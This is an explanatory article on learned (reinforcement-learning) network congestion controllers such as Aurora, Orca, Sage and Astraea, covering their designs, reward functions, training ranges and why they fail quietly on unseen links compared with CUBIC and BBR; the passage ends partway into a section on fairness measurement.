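# Why learned network congestion controllers fail under conditions they were not trained on

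## How congestion control works and what it means to fail quietly

Congestion control is how a computer on a network sets its sending rate, using feedback about delivery, delay and loss. Data travels in packets, and a stream of packets from one sender to one receiver is called a flow. The link whose capacity limits the flow is called the bottleneck. When senders transmit faster than the bottleneck can carry, packets wait in its buffer, and once the buffer is full, the link drops the excess. When they transmit more slowly, some of the capacity goes unused.

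For decades people wrote these rules by hand, and two of the resulting controllers, CUBIC and BBR, are now very widely used. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2019) presented Aurora, a controller whose rule came from training a neural network, and others followed. Several of these learned controllers do well on links like those in their training and badly on others, often without any error or alarm.

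### What a sender can observe

The receiver sends short acknowledgements for the packets that reach it. The sender uses these to work out how much data got through, how long each round trip took and which packets were lost. The round-trip time (RTT) is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement. *When Machine Learning Meets Congestion Control* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists its parts as transmission, propagation, queueing and processing time.

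Jay and colleagues point out that a sender typically gets no explicit information about the link's capacity, the size of its buffer or how the link manages its queue. The sender also isn't told how many other flows are competing, when they come and go, or which controllers they run. Link speeds alone span eleven orders of magnitude or more, from a few bits per second to hundreds of gigabits per second, according to *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), the current specification of BBR.

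The feedback is also ambiguous. A missing packet may mean that a buffer was full or that a phone moved from one base station to another. A long RTT may mean a long queue or a long cable. A single measurement cannot distinguish these causes, but a history of measurements can help, because loss from congestion rises with the sending rate and random loss does not.

### One link in numbers

Take a bottleneck of 100 Mbps on a path with a base RTT (the RTT when all queues are empty) of 20 ms. Capacity multiplied by base RTT gives the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), the amount of data that must be in flight to fill the link without queueing:

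100,000,000 bits/s × 0.02 s = 2,000,000 bits = 250 KB

That is about 167 packets of 1,500 bytes. In *BBR*, the article that describes the controller of that name, Cardwell, Cheng and colleagues compare the path to a pipe whose length is the propagation time and whose narrowest diameter is the bottleneck capacity. The BDP is the pipe's volume.

A sender controls the data in flight through its congestion window, the amount it may have outstanding before it must wait for acknowledgements. If the bottleneck's buffer also holds 250 KB, and the flow has the link to itself, the window has these effects:

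| Congestion window | Throughput | RTT | State of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 KB | 50 Mbps | 20 ms | Idle half the time |
| 250 KB | 100 Mbps | 20 ms | Full, no queue |
| 375 KB | 100 Mbps | 30 ms | Full, 125 KB queued |
| 500 KB | 100 Mbps | 40 ms | Full, buffer full; anything more is lost |

A window larger than 250 KB only adds delay, but the sender does not know this threshold. It can estimate the base RTT from the lowest RTT it has observed, called the minimum RTT, but this estimate is wrong if the queue never emptied or the route has since changed. Capacity is harder to estimate because the sender can find it only by trying to exceed it.

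### CUBIC and BBR

CUBIC takes packet loss as its sign of congestion. On a loss it stores the current window as W_max, cuts the window to 0.7 of its size, and regrows it along the curve

W(t) = C(t − K)³ + W_max

where W is in packets, t is the time in seconds since regrowth began, C is 0.4 and K is the time the curve needs to get back to W_max. Growth is quick at first, flattens near the old maximum, and speeds up again if no loss occurs there. Xu, Ha and colleagues, in *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks*, the standard that defines it, record that CUBIC is the default in the Linux, Windows and Apple systems. On the example link it loses packets once the window passes 500 KB, drops to 350 KB and takes about six seconds to climb back. The link stays full all that time, but the queue never falls below 100 KB, which adds 8 to 20 ms to every trip. Engineers call such excess queueing bufferbloat.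 Loss that has nothing to do with congestion does more damage. In Xu and colleagues' model, one loss in every hundred packets holds the average window to 12 packets, whether the RTT is 10 ms or 100 ms. Twelve packets every 20 ms come to about 7 Mbps, on a link that could carry 100.

BBR instead estimates the two quantities that make up the BDP. It multiplies the highest delivery rate over its last two probing cycles, which it takes as the capacity, by the lowest RTT of the last ten seconds, which it takes as the base RTT. It then sends at about the estimated capacity. Every few seconds it speeds up to 1.25 times that rate to find out whether more gets through, then slows to 0.9 times to drain any queue it built. If five seconds pass without a new low RTT, it halves the data in flight for at least 200 ms so that the queue can empty, which reduces throughput by roughly 2%. Cardwell and colleagues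 designed the current version to keep full throughput with average loss of up to 1%, the level that severely reduces CUBIC's throughput in the example. Duke and Fairhurst report in *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, guidance from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets Internet standards, that the first version of BBR caused sustained packet loss when several BBR flows shared a buffer smaller than about 1.5 BDP (375 KB on the example link). Later versions fixed this fault.

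### Learning the rule instead

Reinforcement learning replaces the hand-written rule with one that emerges from trial and scoring. Jay and colleagues set the task up as follows. Time runs in short intervals. At the start of each interval the sender picks a rate, holds it, and collects statistics from the acknowledgements. The *state* is a short history of those statistics, for instance whether delay is rising and how it compares with the lowest delay so far. The *action* is a change in the sending rate. The *reward* is a score for the interval, which goes up with throughput and down with delay and loss. The *policy* is the mapping from state to action, here a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

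E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ], with 0 ≤ γ < 1

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count somewhat less. The total matters because raising the rate often increases throughput immediately, while the queue it builds causes harm a little later.

People choose the reward, and that choice shapes how the trained policy behaves. A policy that gives up throughput to keep queues short may be doing what it was rewarded for.

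The controller's state contains recent statistics but not the link's capacity, its buffer size or the behaviour of other senders, so the problem is partially observable. Two very different links can produce the same statistics but need opposite responses. The best a policy can do then is take the action that worked best on average across the training links that looked similar, so its behaviour depends on which links those were and how many there were of each.

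Training takes many trials, so researchers mostly run them on artificial links. A simulator computes what would happen to each packet. Jay and colleagues' simulator is fast because it tracks only each packet's sender, its delay and whether the link dropped it. Emulation sends real packets through software that imitates a chosen link, which is slower but includes the timing quirks of a real operating system.

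A policy's training range is the span of capacities, delays, buffer sizes, loss rates and competing flows included in its training. An unseen condition is a network state, or a pattern of change, that training did not include. For example, if a policy was trained only on links of constant capacity, a link that alternates between two capacities is an unseen condition, even if training included both capacities.

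### Three causes of poor performance

A learned controller can perform poorly outside its training range, but it doesn't always. Aurora was trained on links with delays of 50 ms and above and performed poorly at 1 ms, where noise from real packet processing, which the simulator didn't include, was as large as the delay. But the same policy kept links almost full at more than twenty times the highest capacity it was trained on.

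A controller can also fail within its training range, because the policy learned some part of it badly. The range does not show how thoroughly training covered the conditions inside it. If a trainer draws capacity, delay, buffer size and loss rate independently and uniformly, only one link in 10,000 falls in the lowest tenth of all four, so a policy can do terribly on those links with little effect on its average reward. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes ReGuard, a tool that searches a controller's training environment for such weak spots. The congestion controller tested was Sage, a policy trained on records of hand-designed controllers at work. On average, Sage fell short of the best of three hand-designed controllers by 63.8% in the scenarios the search found and by 1.7% on ordinary traces. Some of the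 search's scenarios may still count as unseen, since a search of the same environment can produce sequences of link changes that Sage's training data never contained.

The remaining cause is misleading measurements, which can affect any controller that relies on them, whether or not it was trained. Satellite and cellular links, for example, can switch a flow to a path with a very different base RTT. Suppose the base RTT of the example link jumps from 20 to 60 ms. The true BDP would rise to 750 KB, but BBR would keep calculating it from the old 20 ms minimum until that expired, up to ten seconds later. Its window, normally twice the estimated BDP, would stop near 500 KB and limit the flow to about two thirds of the link's capacity.

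*CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested this dependence by falsifying the minimum RTT by up to 50% in either direction, with an adversary trained to choose the most harmful errors. BBR's use of the link fell from 81% to 67%, and that of Vegas, an older hand-designed controller that watches delay, fell from 71% to 60%. Two learned controllers suffered less: Orca fell from 81% to 74% and Canopy from 94% to 92%. The test covered only one signal and four controllers, but it shows that when a learned controller performs badly, learning need not be the cause. It is therefore useful to check whether a hand-designed controller that depends on the same signal also performs badly. If it does, training on a wider range of conditions may not fix the problem.

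### Regret, and why low throughput proves little

Suppose a flow on the 100 Mbps link is delivering 8 Mbps. The controller may not be at fault. A weak radio signal may have reduced the link's capacity to 8 Mbps, or eleven other flows may be sharing the link, making an equal share a little over 8 Mbps. The application may have only 8 Mbps of data to send, or the receiver may be accepting no more. When the application or receiver limits the rate, Xu and colleagues require CUBIC to stop growing its window, and BBR normally discards the low delivery rates it measures because they don't reflect the path's capacity. A better controller would not have helped much in any of these cases. But the link may also be almost empty, with the controller mistaking a few random losses for congestion and leaving the other 92 Mbps unused.

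Regret separates these cases. It is the gap between what a controller achieved and the best result achievable under the same conditions. Hè and colleagues write it as

R(e) = J(π*ₑ; e) − J(π; e)

where e is a scenario (a sequence of link conditions over time), J is the expected total reward, π is the controller under test and π*ₑ is the best policy for that scenario. If the scenario is hopeless for everyone, both terms are low and the regret is small.

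Their reward for congestion control adds 0.60 times throughput as a share of capacity to 0.25 times base RTT divided by current RTT, then subtracts 0.15 times loss as a share of capacity. On the example link with 1% random loss, a controller delivering 8 Mbps with no queue scores about 0.30 per interval. One delivering 99 Mbps at an RTT of 25 ms scores about 0.79, so the first controller's regret is 0.49. If capacity really had fallen to 8 Mbps, a controller delivering the same 8 Mbps without queueing or loss would score 0.85, the maximum, and have zero regret.

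Nobody can compute the true best policy for a changing network, so Hè and colleagues use a stand-in: the best performer among BBR, CUBIC and NewReno, an older loss-based controller. Each runs in its own copy of the emulated network, with the same link changes at the same moments. The stand-in can't outperform the true best policy, so the measured gap is a lower bound on the true gap. A small measured gap therefore doesn't show that a controller performs well, since all three references may be doing badly too. The gap also depends on the weights, and someone who cared mainly about delay would rank the same runs differently.

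### Quiet failure

A quiet failure is a large, avoidable loss of performance that produces no error, crash or alarm. A software crash, by contrast, leaves visible signs, such as a dropped connection or a log entry, that lead someone to investigate. The avoidable loss is the controller's regret, the gap between its performance and the best possible under the same conditions. A flow over a broken link is slow, but its controller has not failed if no other controller could have done better.

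Hè and colleagues found that, on a fast link with intermittent packet loss, BBR stayed near capacity while Sage cut its rate sharply at the losses and ended with 94% less throughput. At that ratio, a file that takes one minute to send under BBR takes about seventeen under Sage, though it still arrives intact. Because they were searching for such conditions, the result shows how bad the failure can be, not how often it happens.

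A failure like this is hard to notice for two reasons. First, a neural network returns an output even for inputs unlike anything in its training, and unless someone adds a check, nothing marks that output as less trustworthy than any other. Second, the symptoms, a low delivery rate with some loss, are the same ones a poor link would produce. To tell the two apart, an operator needs to know how another controller would have performed on the same path at the same moment. An emulator can replay those conditions to make the comparison, but a live network cannot.

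Hand-designed controllers also fail quietly. CUBIC can run at 7 Mbps on a clear 100 Mbps link without triggering an alarm. But CUBIC's rule is short enough to analyse, so engineers can work out in advance how much throughput it will lose at a given loss rate. No comparable formula exists for a trained network, so engineers generally have to search for the conditions in which it performs badly. Duke and Fairhurst advise running experimental controllers only where someone is actively measuring them and can switch them off. For a learned controller, those measurements would have to include some comparison with an alternative.

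## Aurora and Orca: how they were built, trained and first tested

Much of the evidence on how learned controllers fail comes from two designs, Aurora (2019) and Orca (2020), or from controllers that reuse parts of them. Both are early designs that researchers still build on. *Multi-Objective Congestion Control* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2021) reuses Aurora's inputs and rate formula in MOCC, a policy that can favour throughput or delay depending on the application. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses Aurora's code to test a new way of choosing training links. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) adds formal verification to Orca's training, producing the controller now known as Canopy. Astraea, the subject of *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (Liao, Tian and colleagues, 2024), takes its window formula from Aurora and its tolerance of short queues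 from Orca.

### Aurora's design

Aurora grew out of PCC, an earlier family of controllers that learn while they run. A PCC sender holds a rate for a short interval, scores the outcome and moves towards rates that score better. Jay and colleagues kept the intervals but replaced the live search with a policy trained in advance. After each interval the sender calculates three numbers:

- the latency gradient, which is how fast the delay is rising or falling
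- the latency ratio, which is the interval's mean delay divided by the lowest mean delay of any interval so far
- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged

Jay and colleagues deliberately avoided statistics such as the delay in milliseconds, which differ between connections simply because the links differ. The latency gradient shows the benefit. When a sender transmits at a rate x above the link's capacity C, the queueing delay q grows at

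dq/dt = (x − C) / C

A sender that exceeds capacity by 10% adds a tenth of a second of delay every second, whether the link carries 2 Mbps or 200 Mbps. Because the policy receives the same input in both cases, it may still respond sensibly on fast links after training only on slow ones.

The network receives these numbers for the last ten intervals, 30 values in all. Two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons turn them into a single output, a. The whole network has only 1,537 adjustable parameters, and Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, trained a copy in about 20 minutes on one machine. The output changes the sending rate x as follows:

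xₜ = xₜ₋₁ × (1 + αaₜ) if aₜ ≥ 0

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ / (1 − αaₜ) if aₜ < 0

The factor α is 0.025, a small value that damps oscillation. If the output is 1 at every step, the rate grows by 2.5% per interval and doubles in about 28 intervals. The length of an interval is proportional to the RTT. If each interval lasted exactly one RTT, doubling would take about 0.6 seconds on a 20 ms path and 14 seconds on a 500 ms path.

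Jay and colleagues also tried simpler versions. Linear policies did noticeably worse than even a network with one layer. A policy that received data from only the latest interval never caught up with the others in the training time allowed, while one that received two intervals eventually did about as well as one that received ten. A likely reason is that a single interval can't show whether the last rate change helped or hurt. With the discount factor γ set to 0, so that only the immediate reward counted, training produced no useful policy. With γ at 0.5 it eventually produced a reasonable one, and with γ at 0.99 it did so much faster.

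The reward for each interval was

10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a share of the packets sent. One more packet per second was thus worth as much as 10 ms less latency, or half a percentage point less loss.

Jay and colleagues chose these weights to balance throughput against latency on the training links, and the same weights give a different balance on other links. On the fastest training link, full throughput added 5,000 points to the reward, and filling the longest queue subtracted nearly 6,000. On a 100 Mbps link, full throughput would add more than 83,000 points, and filling the same queue would subtract fewer than 400. This doesn't affect a policy that has already been trained, because the reward is used only in training. But retraining Aurora on fast links with the same weights would probably produce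 a policy that lets queues grow much longer. Widening the training range can therefore change how a policy trades latency for throughput, as well as which links it works on.

### Aurora's training range and its designers' tests

Jay and colleagues trained Aurora in a simulator, on links whose properties stayed fixed throughout each run. They then tested it on a much wider range:

| Property | Training | Tests |
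|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 100–500 packets per second (1.2–6 Mbps) | 1–128 Mbps |
| Latency | 50–500 ms | 1–512 ms |
| Queue size | 2–2,981 packets | 1–10,000 packets |
| Random loss | 0–5% | 0–8% |
| Changes during a run | None | Capacity, in some tests |
| Senders | One | One |

The simulator drew capacity, latency and loss uniformly from the ranges in the table. It drew queue sizes on a logarithmic scale, so about half the training links had queues of 77 packets or fewer. Each run began with the sender transmitting at 30% to 150% of the link's capacity. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) notes that this leads mostly to low congestion. Training therefore included few severe overloads.

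Jay and colleagues tested Aurora in emulation, with one sender on one link for two minutes at a time. The standard test link had a capacity of 30 Mbps, a latency of 30 ms, a 1,000-packet queue and no random loss. This link was already outside the training range, since its capacity was five times the highest used in training and its latency was well below the lowest. They varied one property of the link at a time and compared Aurora with CUBIC and with PCC Vivace, a later member of the PCC family.

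Aurora kept the link almost full at every capacity from 1 to 128 Mbps, with far less delay than CUBIC and about as much as Vivace. Its throughput matched Vivace's at every queue size and was well above CUBIC's. It also stayed near capacity at higher rates of random loss than either. Jay and colleagues called Aurora "surprisingly robust to environments outside the scope of its training". The choice of inputs probably explains part of its robustness to changes in capacity.

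The same inputs probably contributed to Aurora's poor result at 1 ms. Jay and colleagues traced that result to about 1 ms of packet-processing noise that was missing from the simulator. An extra 1 ms raises the latency ratio from 1 to 1.02 on a 50 ms path, but to 2 on a 1 ms path. In the simulator, a ratio of 2 meant a queue had built up. Adding 1 ms links to the training range would probably not have solved the problem on its own, because the simulated links would still have had no noise.

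Aurora coped better with changing capacity, even though its training links never changed. In one test, the capacity moved every five seconds to a random value between 16 and 32 Mbps. Aurora nearly matched BBR's throughput with significantly less delay. Compared with Copa, a hand-designed controller that watches delay, it had 4.2% more throughput and 16% more delay. Another demonstration used a link that alternated between 20 and 40 Mbps. Mbrice and Liu repeated it in 2026 with a policy they had trained themselves, which used 93.8% of the capacity, compared with 65.5% for CUBIC. Their simulator was a simplified version of the original, so the result confirms that the training method works in similar conditions but provides little evidence about real networks.

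Jay and colleagues called their evaluation preliminary and named several open problems. Aurora might treat other flows unfairly. Training it alongside conventional senders could make this worse, because the policy might learn to cause packet loss so that the others would slow down. A single reward also can't suit every application, a problem MOCC later addressed. They could not guarantee performance outside the training range, and suggested detecting unfamiliar conditions and switching to a conventional controller.

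### Orca: a policy on top of CUBIC

Abbasloo, Yen and Chao (2020), in *Classic Meets Modern*, argued that designs like Aurora, which completely replace the hand-written rules, had practical problems with overhead, convergence and performance on unseen networks. They proposed Orca, a hybrid that combines a learned policy with CUBIC. CUBIC's rules don't depend on training data, so the controller would still have a working mechanism when the policy's inputs were unfamiliar.

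Orca has two layers. CUBIC adjusts the congestion window with each acknowledgement, as it would on its own. At regular intervals, the policy then multiplies that window:

new window = 2²ᵃ × CUBIC's window, with a between −1 and 1

An output of −1 cuts Orca's window to a quarter, 0 leaves it unchanged and 1 quadruples it. Aurora would need 56 intervals, with an output of 1 in each, to quadruple its rate, which Orca can do in one decision.

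Yang and colleagues list the policy's inputs as average throughput, loss rate, queueing delay, the number of acknowledgements, the time since the last report and a smoothed RTT. The network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, with more than 65,000 connections between those layers alone. Its reward is

[(throughput − ζ × loss) / delay] ÷ [highest throughput / lowest delay]

The highest throughput and lowest delay are those observed so far, and ζ sets how heavily loss counts. Any delay up to a fixed multiple of the lowest counts as the lowest, so a short queue does not lower the score. On the example link, without loss, sending 100 Mbps at 20 ms scores 1. Sending 50 Mbps at 20 ms scores 0.5, as does sending 100 Mbps at 40 ms if 40 ms exceeds the tolerated delay.

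Because this reward compares each result with the best on the same link, its balance between throughput and delay doesn't shift on faster links as Aurora's does. But the reward depends on remembered values, so after a move to a longer route, the outdated minimum RTT makes the path look congested. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) identifies this dependence as the reason Orca responds poorly to changes in base RTT. According to the paper, Orca's training included stepwise changes in capacity but no changes in RTT, so the policy could not learn that RTT can rise for reasons other than congestion.

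The range of links used in training also matters. Yang and colleagues trained C3, which follows Orca's network design and learning algorithm, on links with capacities of 6 to 192 Mbps, minimum RTTs of 4 to 400 ms and buffers of 3 KB to 96 MB. The capacity range is far wider than Aurora's and the shortest delays are much shorter, though each link's capacity stayed constant during training. Orca's own training range may have been different.

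Abbasloo and colleagues tested Orca on Internet testbeds around the world and on emulated links, and reported consistently high performance. One of their set-ups had a one-way delay of 20 ms, a capacity that varied between 20 and 30 Mbps, and 0.02% random loss. When Ma and colleagues simulated a similar network, Orca and Aurora both had higher throughput than CUBIC and Vegas, and kept this advantage as capacity changed.

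### Why CUBIC does not bound the damage

Keeping the multiplier between a quarter and four limits how much a bad policy can change CUBIC's window in one step, but the total change can be larger. CUBIC continues from each changed value, so successive multiplications compound, and the window may become very different from the one CUBIC would have reached by itself.

A 250 KB window fills the example link. Multiplying it by a quarter reduces it to 62.5 KB, enough for 25 Mbps. If the policy does this twice more before CUBIC has regrown the window, about 4 KB is left, which is fewer than three packets and allows less than 2 Mbps. CUBIC can take seconds to recover from just one of its own cuts, so a policy that keeps cutting can hold the window down indefinitely.

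Yang and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour on a link whose capacity changed during the run. Delays were low, and CUBIC raised the window above 100 packets to use the available capacity, but Orca's policy kept bringing it back below 50, so the sending rate stayed low for a prolonged period. They added no noise to the measurements in this run, although Orca also proved sensitive to noise in another. They built the pattern of capacity changes by hand while studying Orca's weaknesses, so the run shows that Orca can fail this way even though it includes CUBIC, but not how often it does.

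The policy can also cancel CUBIC's response to congestion. CUBIC cuts the window by 30% after a loss, and the policy only has to multiply the window by about 1.43 to undo the cut, which takes an output of 0.26. If it does this after every loss, Orca no longer backs off when the buffer is full. Liao and colleagues suspect that this is why Orca shares links unstably, because CUBIC's fairness depends on flows slowing down after losses.

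The same freedom lets Orca improve on CUBIC. With 1% random loss, CUBIC's window averages 12 packets. Multiplying it by four once would raise it to only 48, and the example link takes 167 to fill. To fill the link, the policy has to override CUBIC repeatedly, and do so after losses that look much like those from a full buffer. A stricter limit, such as one based on the window CUBIC would have had without the policy's changes, would restrict the damage but also bring back much of CUBIC's weakness.

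Orca therefore behaves exactly like CUBIC only while the policy's output is 0, and nothing in the formula moves the output towards 0 when the inputs are unfamiliar. Because including CUBIC is not enough to show that the hybrid will work on unseen networks, the policy's behaviour has to be tested there.

### What single-flow tests by designers can show

In a test of one flow on an emulated link, the experimenter knows the link's capacity and no other sender is using it, so a large shortfall in throughput has few possible causes. The best achievable result is also easier to calculate than on a shared link, so regret is easier to estimate. Aurora's tests made good use of these advantages, and their results across capacities are strong evidence that learned controllers do not always fail outside their training range.

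Mazilu and colleagues are more critical of tests with a single flow. A lone flow exercises congestion control only when it sends faster than the link can carry, and its rate soon settles after that. In their view, such tests measure how well a controller takes up free capacity, but not how it shares a link or responds to sudden congestion. This criticism is fair for the tests on constant links, but less so for Aurora's test with changing capacity, where the sender had to find a new rate every five seconds.

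Mazilu and colleagues' criticism of Orca's Internet tests is harder to answer. Abbasloo and colleagues sent single flows within and between continents, and it is unclear whether those flows encountered congestion. If they didn't, the results show that Orca can run on real paths and use spare capacity, but not that it can control congestion on them. Mazilu and colleagues also point out that the emulated tests of excess queueing covered several BDPs, but those of how Orca shares a link with conventional senders covered only one.

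Competition is the largest gap, because a lone flow never has to share the link. Aurora trained without other flows, and its reward had no term for them. A policy could therefore get the highest score in every single-flow test and still take almost all of a shared link. Later work suggests that Aurora does something close to this. In Mbrice and Liu's simulator, it took 9.5 times the throughput of a competing CUBIC flow. Training the same kind of policy with more senders is not enough to fix the problem. Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, applied Aurora's learning algorithm to a simulated data centre with many senders, and it failed in all their benchmarks. One difficulty is that the other senders are learning too, so each policy trains in a network that keeps changing.

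Varying one property at a time also leaves most combinations untested. With four properties and seven settings for each, this method takes 28 tests, whereas covering every combination would take 2,401. Aurora's sweeps included no link with high capacity, a tiny queue and heavy loss, for example. Recorded network conditions are even less orderly, and a policy that Xia and colleagues trained on Aurora's original range did much worse than BBR on cellular and wired traces.

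Long tests can hide a slow start as well. If its output were 1 in every interval, a sender starting at 1.2 Mbps would need about 190 intervals to reach 128 Mbps. At 30 ms per interval, that is just under six seconds, which makes little difference to a two-minute average, but a short download could finish before then.

Even a thorough evaluation of one trained policy may not apply to another trained the same way. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* describes an experiment with more than 100 Aurora policies that differed only in the random seed used in training. The researchers selected 16 that scored well on ordinary training links over 40,000 runs, then tested them on links with small buffers, where the sender could start at up to eight times the link's capacity. Only seven did well. The other nine had the same design, the same training range and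 good scores within it, so a designer could not have used any of these to predict that they would fail.

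## Independent tests in emulated networks

Designers usually choose the test links for their own controllers, and each team chooses differently, so their published results are hard to compare. In 2025 Mazilu and colleagues, at the University of Sussex, ran the same emulated tests on four designs: Orca (the hybrid of CUBIC and a trained policy), Sage, Astraea and PCC Vivace. They also tested CUBIC and BBRv3, the current version of BBR, for comparison. The experiments took 404 hours and covered 6,270 flows, and the code and data are public.

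All the tests ran on one 24-core machine. Software delayed packets to imitate distance, capped the rate at the bottleneck, and dropped new arrivals when the buffer was full. The group used the trained models the designers had released and generally ran each experiment five times. Sage needed an older Linux kernel that would not run on their hardware, so they ran Sage in a virtual machine. They also ran the other controllers there and got consistent results, so the virtual machine is unlikely to explain Sage's behaviour.

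Mazilu and colleagues left Aurora out of their 2025 comparison to keep the plots readable. Two of them, Giacomoni and Parisis, had studied it extensively in 2024 and found that it performed poorly, particularly when several flows competed with each other or with conventional senders. The two Sussex studies share authors and methods, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Liao and colleagues had a competing design, Astraea, to promote, but they used different software and found the same problem. On an 80 Mbps link with a 60 ms base RTT and a buffer of eight BDP, one Aurora flow left the other flows no bandwidth.

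The Sussex group could test only controllers with public code and models. That excluded Jury, a 2025 design meant to share links fairly over a wider range of network conditions than Astraea does.

### Sage, Astraea and Vivace

In *Computers Can Learn from The Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control*, Yen, Abbasloo and Chao (2023) trained Sage on records of existing controllers, including CUBIC, Vegas and BBRv2. Some records cover a single flow on a link whose conditions change. Others cover a flow sharing a link with CUBIC, and for these the reward includes a score for how well the two share the link.

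Astraea is the only one of the trained controllers here with fairness between its own flows in its reward. Liao and colleagues trained it with two to five flows on the same link, all using the same policy. The reward for each interval is

0.1 × T − 0.02 × D − L − 0.02 × F − 0.01 × S

where T is total throughput as a share of capacity, D is delay beyond a tolerated amount, L is loss relative to throughput, F is the spread in throughput between flows, and S is the variation in each flow's throughput over time. A running sender cannot see the other flows' throughput, so F plays a part only in training. The resulting policy accepts more queueing delay when its own throughput is low. Flows in the same queue experience the same queueing delay, so slow flows raise their windows while fast ones reduce theirs.

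The training links had capacities of 40 to 160 Mbps, base RTTs of 10 to 140 ms and buffers of 0.1 to 16 BDP.

Vivace has no training phase, and therefore no training range. Like earlier PCC controllers, it moves towards better-scoring rates while it runs. The score is

x⁰·⁹ − 900 × x × (dRTT/dt) − 11.25 × x × L

where x is the sending rate in Mbps, dRTT/dt is how fast the RTT is growing, and L is the share of packets lost. This makes Vivace a useful comparison. If it fails in the same way as the trained controllers, gaps in their training are probably not the only cause.

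### Two flows on one link

In the basic fairness test, two flows with the same controller and the same base RTT shared a 100 Mbps link. The first ran for 2,000 RTTs, and the second joined a quarter of the way through. Mazilu and colleagues measured only the last 500 RTTs, so the second flow had about 1,000 RTTs to reach its share before measurement began. They compared the flows' goodput, the rate at which useful data reaches the application. A goodput ratio of 1 means equal shares, and 0.5 means that one flow got twice as much as the other.

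They repeated the test at base RTTs from 20 to 200 ms and with three buffer sizes:

| Controller | Buffer of 0.2 BDP | Buffer of 1 BDP | Buffer of 4 BDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Less fair than CUBIC | Ratio below 0.5 throughout | Fairer than CUBIC at some base RTTs |
| Sage | Less fair and erratic at several base RTTs | Fair | Fair |
| Astraea | Fair up to 140 ms, less so from 160 ms | Fair up to 140 ms, less so from 160 ms | Fair up to 140 ms, less so from 160 ms |
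| Vivace | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| CUBIC | Fair | Fair | Less fair |
| BBRv3 | Fair | Fair | Substantially unfair |

Orca's result at one BDP means that if the link was full, one flow had at least 67 Mbps and the other at most 33 Mbps. Orca's designers had argued that it would inherit fairness from CUBIC, but its reward does not compare flows, and its policy can override CUBIC's cuts to the congestion window.

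BBRv3's poor result with the deepest buffer came from unlucky timing. The second flow could not get much capacity at first if it started just after the first flow had briefly reduced its data in flight to measure the base RTT. It then left its start-up phase too early, with a capacity estimate that was far too low. CUBIC flows take longer to even out with a deep buffer because it fills less often, which makes losses rarer.

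### Failures outside the training range

Astraea provides the clearest evidence that leaving the training range can cause a failure. The link's capacity, all three buffer sizes and the number of flows were within its training range, and only the base RTT exceeded it. At a base RTT of 80 ms, the two flows' windows differed by about 50 packets, when an equal share was about 333 packets. At 160 to 200 ms, the shares became less equal.

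The policy's short input history may explain the decline in fairness. Astraea makes a decision every 30 ms using data from the last five intervals, or 150 ms in all. That covers at least one round trip on every training link but not on a 160 ms path, where a decision has dropped out of the inputs by the time the sender can measure its effect. This is a conjecture, but it fits the point at which fairness declined. Liao and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that feedback on long paths arrives too slowly for a flow to detect the others in time.

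Astraea stayed fair when only one of the flows was outside its training range. Mazilu and colleagues kept one flow's base RTT at 20 ms and raised the other's to as much as 200 ms. Astraea's shares remained close to equal at all three buffer sizes, the best result of any controller tested. The researchers attribute this to a reward that does not depend on RTT and to a fixed decision interval, which lets both flows act equally often. Vivace bases its interval on the RTT, so a 20 ms flow can act about ten times as often as a 200 ms flow, and the flow with the shorter RTT dominated in the tests. The Astraea flow still within the training range may also have made most of the corrections.

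Capacity also affected Astraea, which at a base RTT of 40 ms was the fairest controller on links within its trained capacities but shared bandwidth less evenly outside them. Liao and colleagues had noticed a decline on links of 20 Mbps and 30 ms, and suspected that rounding was the cause. Only 50 packets in flight fill such a link, so two equal flows would each have a window of 25. The policy can change a window by at most 2.5% per decision, which here is less than one packet.

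Sage had trouble with shallow buffers. Its training data did not include buffers as small as 0.2 BDP, which hold only about 33 packets on a 100 Mbps link with a 20 ms base RTT. In the two-flow test, its results varied widely between runs. When it competed with several CUBIC flows at this buffer size, its goodput ranged from about equal to the average CUBIC flow's to about 100 times as high.

Astraea handled an unfamiliar network layout better than an unfamiliar RTT. Mazilu and colleagues set up three 100 Mbps bottlenecks in a row, with one flow crossing all three and three other flows crossing one each. None of the learned controllers had been trained on this layout. An equal split would give the long flow 50 Mbps, while proportional fairness, another common standard, would give it 25 Mbps because it uses three links. Astraea stayed close to the proportional split at every buffer size as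 long as the base RTT was within its trained range. CUBIC and BBRv3 also came close, but Vivace's long flow got much less.

Sage and Astraea also kept delay low outside their training ranges. In a test with four flows and buffers of one or four BDP, Sage added the least delay of all the controllers at base RTTs of both 20 and 200 ms. Astraea also added little, whereas CUBIC and BBRv3 added a lot. On the 200 ms paths, which were beyond the training range of both Sage and Astraea, Sage's flows behaved much like CUBIC's, probably because its training data included CUBIC. Astraea's flows settled quickly, but the first one took far more than its share, a failure that would not have been visible from total throughput and delay alone.

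### Fair queueing in Astraea's tests

Liao and colleagues had reported better results for Astraea on links outside its training range. They tested capacities of 20 to 200 Mbps, base RTTs of 30 to 200 ms and two to eight flows, and measured fairness with Jain's index:

J = (Σxᵢ)² / (n × Σxᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the throughput of flow i and n is the number of flows. Equal shares give an index of 1. Astraea averaged above 0.95 in every scenario, including those at 200 ms.

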